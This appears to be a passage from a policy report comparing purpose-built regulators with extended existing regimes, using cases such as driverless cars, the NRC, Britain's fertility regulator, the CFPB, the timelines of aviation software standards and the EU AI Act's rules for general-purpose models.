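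Another warning sign is a rule that lets a company avoid scrutiny without making its product safer. Scotts avoided scrutiny by changing how it inserted a gene, and Boeing hoped to avoid it by describing MCAS as part of an older system. Regulators should also worry when a product becomes more powerful after its safety assessment, as MCAS did, or when a safety case depends on a number that nobody can support, such as Boeing's four seconds or AECL's one in 100 billion.

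A new agency probably wouldn't have prevented the MAX crashes. The FAA was already a specialist regulator, and Europe's EASA also accepted the aircraft. Boeing employees had planned to describe MCAS to both regulators as an addition to speed trim. Any new agency would have depended on Boeing for information and would probably have delegated work to Boeing's engineers. The FAA lacked a complete account of the design and enough experienced staff to question it. Congress could require manufacturers to provide that account and pay for more experienced staff without replacing the FAA.

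A specialist software regulator would have had a better chance of challenging AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 before anyone was hurt. But the FDA could have hired such specialists, and the Canadian bureau asked for the right protection though it wasn't a software regulator. Neither agency could act on accidents it hadn't heard about, and a new regulator would also have needed a rule requiring hospitals to report them.

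Engineered organisms are the strongest of these cases for new legislation, because extra staff and expertise can't make an animal-drug law fit a salmon. The Department of Agriculture could have done somewhat better under existing law, since a 2000 statute also let it regulate harmful weeds, a power it never fully used in its biotechnology rules. Congress could have passed a single statute in 1986 that based the review of every engineered plant and animal on what the organism might do once released, and left the same three agencies to enforce it.

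## How have purpose-built regimes performed?

Driverless cars offer the closest comparison between extending a regime and building one. The United States has applied a 1966 vehicle-safety statute to them, while the United Kingdom passed a new law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Thousands of driverless cars now operate under the American arrangement. Most of the British Act isn't in force yet, so nobody can judge it by results.

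### Driverless cars under American vehicle law

A carmaker doesn't need federal approval to sell a car in the United States. It certifies for itself that the car meets NHTSA's safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The standards contain no driving test, because states license drivers. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, Waymo's current self-driving cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the company doesn't need the special federal approval that some rivals do.

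A car without those controls needs an exemption. One kind covers research and demonstrations, and NHTSA gave it to 347 imported vehicles between 2016 and 2024. Another, called Part 555, allows commercial use in limited numbers.

Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, whose taxi has no steering wheel, at first certified without an exemption that its vehicles met all federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into the certification in 2022. It closed the investigation in 2025 when it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption, and Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards, according to Just Auto. In July 2026 Zoox got a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. NHTSA accepted that the taxi was at least as safe overall as a compliant car.

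The conditions go well beyond equipment and in effect turn an exemption clause into a small licensing regime. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its taxis off the road in bad weather, and report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent risk, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

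But those conditions bind only Zoox. Waymo has a much larger fleet and avoids them because its cars have steering wheels. Those wheels go unused, and their presence has little to do with how well the software drives. NHTSA also plans to rewrite the equipment standards so that companies may no longer need exemptions. It would then lose its basis for imposing these conditions.

A federal standard for driving performance would solve this problem, and NHTSA has begun work on one with a three-year, $5 million research consortium. NHTSA notes in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that any such standard has to meet the statute's "strict objectivity requirements". An objective test is much easier to write for stopping distance than for how a car should behave around a confused pedestrian.

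Tesla has tried self-certification again, certifying up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs. By September 2026, NHTSA was investigating (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

Once a car is in use, NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, even when the car meets every standard. Zoox has recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke. Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

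States control access to the roads. California requires a safety permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a separate permit from its Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV's rules come from a 2012 state law on autonomous vehicles, so part of the American system is purpose-built too.

By September 2026, Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data (Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

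*Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation by the Department for Transport, cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The distance is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have averaged less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

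It is also hard to know how much credit the regulators deserve, since no federal rule required Waymo to drive this well. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated under the same rules.

### What happened after the Cruise crash?

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

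Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day and showed them video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm's investigation later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. In November of that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

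The regime stopped the fleet in about three weeks, which is reasonably quick, but only because a state agency had the power to suspend its permit. Losing the permit hurt the company far more than the fines, which were trivial for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion.

The evidence was handled less well. Officials depended on Cruise for the video, and the most detailed public account of the crash came from the law firm and an engineering consultancy, both hired by Cruise.

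### The British alternative

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, after a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes how the system should work.

| Question | United States | Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the vehicle before use? | The manufacturer, unless it needs an exemption | The Vehicle Certification Agency |
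| How well must it drive? | No federal standard yet | As safely as careful and competent human drivers, under the draft principles |
| Which company answers for the driving? | This depends on the state | An "authorised self-driving entity" named for each vehicle |
| Who can stop a fleet? | State permit agencies, or NHTSA through its recall powers and exemption conditions | A regulator that can suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
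| Who investigates crashes? | Mainly NHTSA and state agencies | The regulator, and separately a team of no-blame inspectors |

Authorisation is the main innovation. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel safely and legally in the intended places with nobody watching the road. The self-driving entity remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life. If no one in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

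The inspectors follow the model of Britain's air accident investigators. They look for causes and publish recommendations, but they can't impose penalties, and the regulator can't request their evidence. After a crash like Cruise's, an engineer could explain the software's mistake to an inspector without supplying evidence for a fine. A company that misled the regulator could still face prosecution.

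This would probably have produced a better public account of the Cruise crash, but it might not have stopped the fleet any sooner, because the regulator would also have started with the company's data.

The pre-release test has limits too. The government proposes to judge whether a car is "careful and competent" by its behaviour, such as how it anticipates hazards and interacts with other road users. Some respondents to an earlier consultation called this standard too low, while companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be used as a measure. Under any standard, an examiner could watch a car for weeks without seeing how it reacts to a person trapped underneath.

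The authorisation system should start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. One part started early, and companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services since 15 May 2026. In London, the national government can grant a permit only with the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority.

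No company in London had completed even the first stage of that process by September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). London's first "robotaxi" service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying passengers that month under the older law on private hire cars, which requires a licensed driver in the front seat. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial.

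Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at TfL and technical problems as well as the Act. In October TfL had still not given a date for its guidance on when it would consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

Requiring local consent lets a city raise matters that a vehicle-safety agency has no reason to consider. Hubbard points out that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which adds traffic to crowded streets however safe the cars are. San Francisco had no veto in August 2023, when the state's utilities commission approved round-the-clock service by Cruise and Waymo over the city's objections. But a local veto also lets one more body hold up a service.

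### A global rule with a local catch

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and evidence that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and must monitor the vehicles after sale. The forum also had to amend about 90 older regulations so that they would work for such vehicles, including those without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

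The forum adopted the same text under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and each has to carry out the rules through its own regulatory process.

UN News reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. But *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the secretary of the working party behind it expected January 2027, and the British consultation also gives early 2027. American regulators may find the text hard to adopt as it stands, because an audit of a company's safety processes isn't the kind of objective test their statute calls for.

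### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. By the early 1970s, critics accused its managers of playing down their own experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems. The 1973 oil crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganise the government's energy work. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving research and promotion to a new energy administration and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

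The NRC inherited the old agency's regulatory staff and its powers to license, inspect and shut down reactors. The main change was that the staff no longer worked for an organisation that promoted building more reactors.

This didn't immediately change how they worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional attitude had survived inside the NRC. The agency then expanded its programme of stationing inspectors at each plant and tightened its requirements for operator training and control rooms. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and no American power reactor has melted down since.

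The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry set up its own inspection body in 1979 and utilities earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. Its independence also didn't prevent every lapse. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

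Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between regulators and the industry. France didn't make its regulator fully independent until 2006, but by then it had built nearly all its reactors and had not had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Separating regulation from promotion seems to remove one cause of failure, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to do well.

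Critics of the NRC say it made reactors slow and expensive to approve. In 2012 it authorised the construction of new power reactors for the first time since 1978. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review costs them more.

Critics offer a plausible explanation based on the agency's incentives. People blame a safety regulator for accidents but rarely for plants that were never built. After Congress moved the promotion of nuclear power elsewhere, nobody at the NRC was responsible for counting the benefits of approval.

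Still, utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation can increase supervision too, so the NRC may still have contributed to the rise. But two of the four reactors it authorised in 2012, at Vogtle in Georgia, started commercial operation only in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice the original estimate. Most of the delay and extra cost arose after the NRC had licensed them.

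In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of its commissioners. The NRC is still legally separate from the nuclear industry's promoters, but this gives it little protection from a government that wants faster approvals.

### Britain's fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) was created in response to a scientific advance, not a disaster. In 1978, the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), raised questions that no existing regulator could answer, such as whether scientists should experiment on human embryos at all. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to look into them.

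The committee recommended in 1984 that a statutory body should license both treatment and research, and that no one should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament came close to banning embryo research in 1985, when a private member's bill to do so won strong support. Medical organisations set up a voluntary licensing body that year, which inspected clinics until the HFEA took over in 1991.

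The HFEA therefore started with a working model. Many of its early inspectors were part-timers from clinics and universities. But the law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority, and at least half its members come from outside those professions. On the aviation committees, by contrast, specialists write the standards. The HFEA can refuse or withdraw a licence, and doing the work without one is a crime.

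The HFEA has allowed controversial research under conditions. In 2016 it licensed a London laboratory to edit genes in human embryos for research. It also supervised the introduction of mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain diseases. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. Public trust may owe something to the 14-day rule on embryo research, which Warnock defended partly because everyone can count to fourteen. A regulator of frontier models could copy the HFEA's practice of licensing research before there is a product, but would struggle to find such a clear limit.

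The share of UK IVF births that were twins or triplets, which are riskier for mother and babies, fell from about 28% in the 1990s to 6% in 2019. The HFEA had campaigned for doctors to transfer one embryo at a time. Sweden achieved a similar fall earlier through its own rules, so the improvement didn't require this kind of agency.

The HFEA has also missed serious failings. In 2002 a clinic in Leeds was found to have used the wrong man's sperm, and an inquiry criticised the regulator's inspections. A later audit found missing or faulty parenthood consent forms at almost half of the licensed clinics, so some parents had to ask a court to confirm that their children were legally theirs.

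The statute also became outdated quickly, because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. In 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament rushed through a ban on reproductive cloning. Higher courts then decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. Ten years after the HFEA opened, judges were stretching a definition in a purpose-built law to cover a new technique, much as American officials had stretched the definition of "drug" to cover a salmon.

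### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven US agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Its main concerns were inflation and the stability of banks. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a separate consumer agency in 2007, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010.

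The CFPB took over powers from all seven agencies and opened in July 2011 with several hundred employees, many of them from the older regulators. It could write rules, examine large banks, and sue companies for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Congress also gave it authority over mortgage companies and payday lenders that no federal agency had regularly examined.

The CFPB says it had obtained about $21 billion for consumers by early 2025 through refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. The total shows that it used its powers, but not whether borrowers were better off overall, because it leaves out any effect the agency's rules had on the price or availability of credit. Lenders argue that the rules made credit more expensive or harder to get.

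Congress had tried to protect the bureau from politics. Its money came from the Federal Reserve instead of annual budgets, and the president could remove its single director only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020. That year the bureau, under a new director, withdrew the central part of its 2017 rule on payday loans before lenders had to comply.

The reversal in 2025 went much further. In February an acting director told staff to stop most of their work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve. Putting the powers in one agency had made consumer protection a priority there, but it also meant that opponents had only that agency to disable.

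### Why the records are hard to compare

*Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) found from case studies of US agencies that governments often create agencies after a clear crisis and usually assemble them from existing units instead of starting from scratch. Both patterns make it harder to compare new agencies with old ones.

Comparing the years just before and after an agency's creation can overstate the agency's effect. Suppose an industry averages two serious accidents a year, and the number varies only by chance. It will have six or more in about one year out of 60. If the government founds an agency after such a year, accidents will probably fall back towards two. A fall from six to two would make the agency appear to have prevented two-thirds of accidents, even if it did nothing.

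The bias can also make purpose-built agencies look worse than they are. A government that creates an agency because the old regulators couldn't cope gives it the hardest problems, so the agency may have a worse record than an older one that does easier work. The CFPB, for instance, took on lenders that other regulators had neglected.

The older agencies had similar beginnings. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. It gave the FDA the power to review the safety of new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Both agencies look established today partly because they have had decades to hire specialists and correct their early mistakes, so it would be fairer to compare a new agency with the FAA of the 1960s than with the FAA today.

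Nuclear power allows a somewhat better test, because several countries ran similar reactors under regulators with different degrees of independence. Driverless cars could soon allow another, because Waymo plans to operate in London and may eventually run similar software under both the American and British systems. Researchers could then compare its crash rate in each city with that of local human drivers, which would at least remove differences between developers.

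## How long does each route take?

The EU wrote a new law, the AI Act, in about four and a half years, while the aviation industry took seven to produce DO-178C. However, most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. Use can also come before legislation, as when one medical-device company used a predetermined change control plan almost three years before Congress put such plans into the statute. A fair comparison should therefore include four dates for each route: when work started, when the text was published, when it took legal effect and when it was first used.

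### Choosing a start date

The start is the hardest of the four to pin down. Adams counted five and a half years of work on DO-178C up to its approval in December 2011. Elliott dates the work from early 2005, when the committee formed and held its first full meeting in London, and Pothon records that RTCA and EUROCAE had agreed in December 2004 to sponsor it. Someone interested mainly in object-oriented programming could count from 2000, when NASA, Boeing and others began a handbook on the subject, and get eleven years.

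Each row of the table counts time from the first formal decision or official proposal, given in brackets. This makes every route look faster than it was, because it leaves out the years when people complained about the old rules but nobody had the job of changing them. "First use" means the first known product, decision or test under the new approach.

| Route | Start of work | Published text | Legal effect | First use | Start to text |
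|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178A | 1983 (committee formed) | 1985 | August 1986 | Not public | About 2 years |
| DO-178B | Summer 1989 (committee formed) | December 1992 | January 1993 | Not public | About 3½ years |
| DO-178C | December 2004 (sponsorship approved) | December 2011 | July 2013 | Not public | 7 years |
| ED-324 | 2019 (committee formed) | Still a draft | None yet | None yet | 7 years so far |
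| FDA change control plans | April 2019 (discussion paper) | December 2022 | December 2022 | February 2020 | 3 years 8 months |
| US nuclear review process for digital controls | February 2016 (commissioners' instruction) | December 2018 | None, as it is guidance | August 2021 | 2 years 10 months |
| US rules for advanced reactors (Part 53) | January 2019 (Congress's instruction) | March 2026 | April 2026 | Too recent for a licence | 7 years 2 months |
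| UK Automated Vehicles Act | March 2018 (law commissions' review) | May 2024 | In stages, with authorisation due in late 2027 | No authorised car yet | 6 years 2 months |
| EU AI Act | February 2020 (white paper) | July 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | August 2025 (developers signed the code of practice) | 4 years 5 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | June 2009 (administration's plan) | July 2010 | July 2011 | July 2012 (first enforcement action) | 1 year 1 month |
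| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 (taskforce announced) | No statute | None | May 2024 (first published test results) | Not applicable |

For the DO-178 standards, legal effect means recognition by the FAA. Those rows have no date of first use because developers don't publish their certification files. The first DO-178, which isn't in the table, took less than two years, from May 1980 to January 1982.

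Extending a regime was not reliably faster than building one. DO-178C took more than eight and a half years from the start of work to full legal effect, the AI Act's main high-risk rules will have taken almost eight, and the British vehicle law will need more than nine. The consumer bureau, a new agency, had its powers after 25 months, but it followed a financial crisis, and Congress mostly gave it powers that other agencies already held. Britain's fertility regulator, also a new agency, opened nine years after the government appointed the Warnock committee in 1982. These cases are too few and too different for an average for either route to be informative.

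The time between a standard's publication and its legal effect varies even more. The FAA recognised DO-178B the month after RTCA published it, but took 19 months to recognise DO-178C. The later package ran to about 700 pages. According to Adams, the FAA still had to write its circular, train its own staff and the company engineers who act for it, prepare checklists for inspectors, and agree on practical details with other authorities.

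### Has the machine-learning standard come out?

ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, was still a draft in early December 2026. Its target publication date has moved twice. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gave 31 December 2025. That August, the committee's presentation to the FAA gave June 2026. EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026 and lists a committee meeting on 7 December.

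The committee's first report, the statement of concerns about existing standards, was also late. It was due within six months under the committee's terms, but SAE International and EUROCAE give its publication date as 30 April 2021, at least 16 months after the committee began.

By February 2024 the committee was refining the draft for balloting, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then held its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) from 1 August to mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. If the committee used all the time between the two ballots, it had to address almost 40 SAE comments a week, plus any from EUROCAE's consultation.

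Companies will also have to wait for help using the standard. The committee had planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026 but now aims for June 2027.

If ED-324 comes out this month and the FAA takes as long to recognise it as it took to recognise DO-178C, American companies will have a recognised standard in July 2028. That would be about nine years after the committee formed, and the first issue would cover only a narrow range of systems.

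### Why does it take so long?

DO-178C was about three years late, so the original plan must have allowed roughly four years. Technical disagreement accounts for part of the delay. Besides the dispute over object-oriented programming, Elliott reports that the model-based supplement still had problems in November 2010, when the committee had meant to finish. The committee planned two more full meetings but cancelled the first. RTCA approved the documents 13 months after that target, and by then there had already been "rumblings" about a DO-178D.

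How long a disagreement delays a standard depends on the voting rule. A committee that needs near-unanimity has to persuade almost everyone who objects, whereas a ministry can listen to the objections and publish anyway, as Britain's did with its defence standard. SAE's 1,800 comments may have included many useful corrections, but the total doesn't show how many concerned safety rather than wording, so nobody can judge from it how much of the delay was worthwhile.

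Legal procedure adds time after the experts have finished. For Part 53, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a draft to the commissioners in March 2023, and the commissioners took a year to vote on it. The agency then revised the draft, published it for comment in October 2024 and issued the final rule 17 months later. The rule still met Congress's deadline of the end of 2027. In Europe, according to Ryan, EASA had still not responded to the comments on its first AI proposal in September 2026, six months after the comment period ended.

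For the British vehicle law, the law commissions published their final report in January 2022, but the government didn't introduce a bill until November 2023. Parliament then passed it in about six months. The main obstacle during those 22 months was probably finding a place in the legislative timetable, which more engineers or a different voting rule would not have fixed.

Staffing is harder to measure, partly because committees depend on volunteers with other jobs. If the DO-178C committee met twice a year for five days, it would have spent about 70 days in full session over seven years. Subgroups worked between meetings, but decisions that needed the whole committee could wait months. Governments can also be short of staff. When the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, it cited missing standards and delays in designating national authorities and the bodies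 that assess products.

Companies were also lobbying for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. In 2026 the EU instead settled on fixed dates, moving the start of the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

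The evidence that missing standards contributed to that postponement is much stronger than the evidence that company influence did. The standards were late, and a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. Companies also benefited from the delay, and some had employees on the committee writing the standards, but outsiders can't tell whether those employees slowed the drafting.

### Approvals before the rules were ready

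Several regulators authorised products before the general rule was finished. In February 2020 the FDA authorised software from Caption Health that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation included a predetermined change control plan, only ten months after the FDA first proposed such plans. The agency could do this because it could judge the plan as part of the device application it was already reviewing.

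The NRC did something similar with digital controls. In 2016 its commissioners rejected a proposed rule based on a newer technical standard and told the staff to modernise the agency's approach. The staff issued interim guidance in December 2018 with a shorter review process, and in August 2021 the NRC used it to approve a digital upgrade at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Changing the commissioners' 1993 policy on faults that could disable several digital systems at once took longer. They didn't expand the accepted ways of dealing with such faults until May 2023.

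Advanced reactors didn't have to wait for Part 53. In December 2023, more than two years before the new rules appeared, the NRC gave Kairos Power permission to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt. It did so under older licensing rules written mainly for water-cooled reactors. This is good evidence that an applicant with enough money and patience can get through an old regime. It is weaker evidence about companies that never applied because they couldn't afford to argue how the older rules should apply to their designs.

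Aviation's interim measures had mixed results. Issue papers let companies use new programming techniques on individual projects, but Adams writes that there was no agreed way to decide how much credit to give a new tool. A company could buy a tool that checked its code automatically and still not know how many manual reviews it could drop.

A company that followed EASA's concept papers on machine learning early should be able to reuse much of its evidence, because the agency is building its rules on them. EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on the second issue of the concept paper, and the ED-324 committee compared its own objectives with a draft of that issue.

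In most of these cases, an official already had the legal power to approve one applicant and a general safety standard to apply. This is an advantage of extending an existing regime, even when the permanent rule takes just as long to write. The UK AI Security Institute also started quickly, publishing test results about a year after the government announced its predecessor. It needed no statute because it was only testing models.

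### How much does AI change in one standards cycle?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. The best verified score rose from 0.51% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November (ARC Prize results, reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

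The rise from under 1% to 70.3% took eight months. Dividing the length of each process by eight gives the number of such periods it contains:

- DO-178C, from sponsorship to publication: 84 ÷ 8 = 10.5 periods.
- DO-178C, from sponsorship to FAA recognition: 103 ÷ 8, or about 13.
- ED-324, from mid-2019 to its current target: 90 ÷ 8, or about 11.
- The FAA's recognition of DO-178C alone: 19 ÷ 8, or about 2.4.

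If a committee had started work on a standard when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and took as long as the one that wrote DO-178C, it would publish the standard in 2033. By then, its first-year assumptions about AI would probably be badly out of date.

But benchmark scores are a poor basis for timing regulation, partly because they depend heavily on how the test is run. In July, OpenAI tripled its scores without changing the model by enabling two settings that let it retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With a similar setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rises from 49.8% to 97.5% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Even on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored lower at low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%).

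The eight-month gain also can't be repeated ten times, because the score stops at 100%. Researchers choose benchmarks that current models fail, so scores on a new one tend to start near zero and may then rise quickly. ARC Prize is already developing a harder successor. It warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A regulator would learn little from the games about whether a model misreads a runway in the rain or helps someone make a weapon.

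How soon a rule's assumptions stop being true matters more to a regulator. The US rule on aircraft systems has survived since 1970, with amendments, because it limits the consequences of a failure regardless of how capable the equipment is. Higher AI scores on puzzle tests don't make that rule obsolete. They also wouldn't invalidate ED-324 for a landing aid whose neural network never changes, though they might make companies keener to use the kinds of AI that the standard excludes.

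EASA published the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024 and proposed the third, which covers more kinds of AI, in June 2026. The guidance therefore needed a major extension after 27 months, before EASA had finished the first set of rules based on the earlier version.

The interval is even shorter for frontier models. OpenAI's best verified result on ARC-AGI-3 came from GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a regulator needed 19 months to accept a method for testing one of these models, the developer would have replaced the model long before the regulator finished, so the method would have to work on its successors to remain useful.

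## What have governments built for advanced AI so far?

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI to existing product laws and creates a new regime, with a new supervisor, for general-purpose models. The UK has relied on its existing regulators and added a testing institute that can't give orders. In the United States, California's law on frontier models is in force and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but Congress has so far produced only bills.

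### Two kinds of product law in the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside assessment of the product and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. The results differ greatly depending on which of the annex's two sections lists the law.

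The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI covered by the laws in Section A, which include medical-device law. For example, the company selling the model described earlier, which looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, generally needs a certificate to sell it in Europe. The certificate comes from a "notified body", a private assessor that a national government has approved. The notified body checks compliance with both medical-device law and the AI Act in the same assessment.

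Section B covers aviation, cars, railways, marine equipment and a few other fields. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to these products, but the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sectoral law.

Companies under Section A have a fixed starting date but may face two overlapping sets of requirements. Section B avoids the overlap, but nothing changes for manufacturers until the sectoral regulator finishes its own rules, which EASA hasn't yet done for aircraft.

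The Act also regulates uses of AI that no product law covers. These are listed in Annex III and include screening job applicants, scoring people for loans and marking exams. Most developers of such systems assess their own compliance, although a notified body must assess some biometric systems. This part of the Act is closer to a purpose-built regime, since many of the companies it covers had never dealt with a product-safety regulator.

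### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the main dates for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
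| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the direct application of the AI Act, after manufacturers complained about having to satisfy two laws at once. For example, a factory robot might have a camera system that stops its arm when someone comes too close. Under the original text, its manufacturer would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Now the Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules, much as it does for aircraft. For other products in Section A, the Omnibus gave the Commission a way to remove duplicated requirements. The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk.

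These changes move the Act towards extending existing regimes. That seems reasonable for machinery, because machinery regulators were already responsible for the risk of a robot hitting someone. But the protection now depends on the Commission writing new requirements that are as demanding as the ones they replace.

### Europe's new regime for general-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models don't depend on any product law. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

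Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

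The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, supervises these developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and seek access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

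Developers don't need a license from the Commission to release a model, though, so the AI Office might not begin evaluating one until millions of people are already using it.

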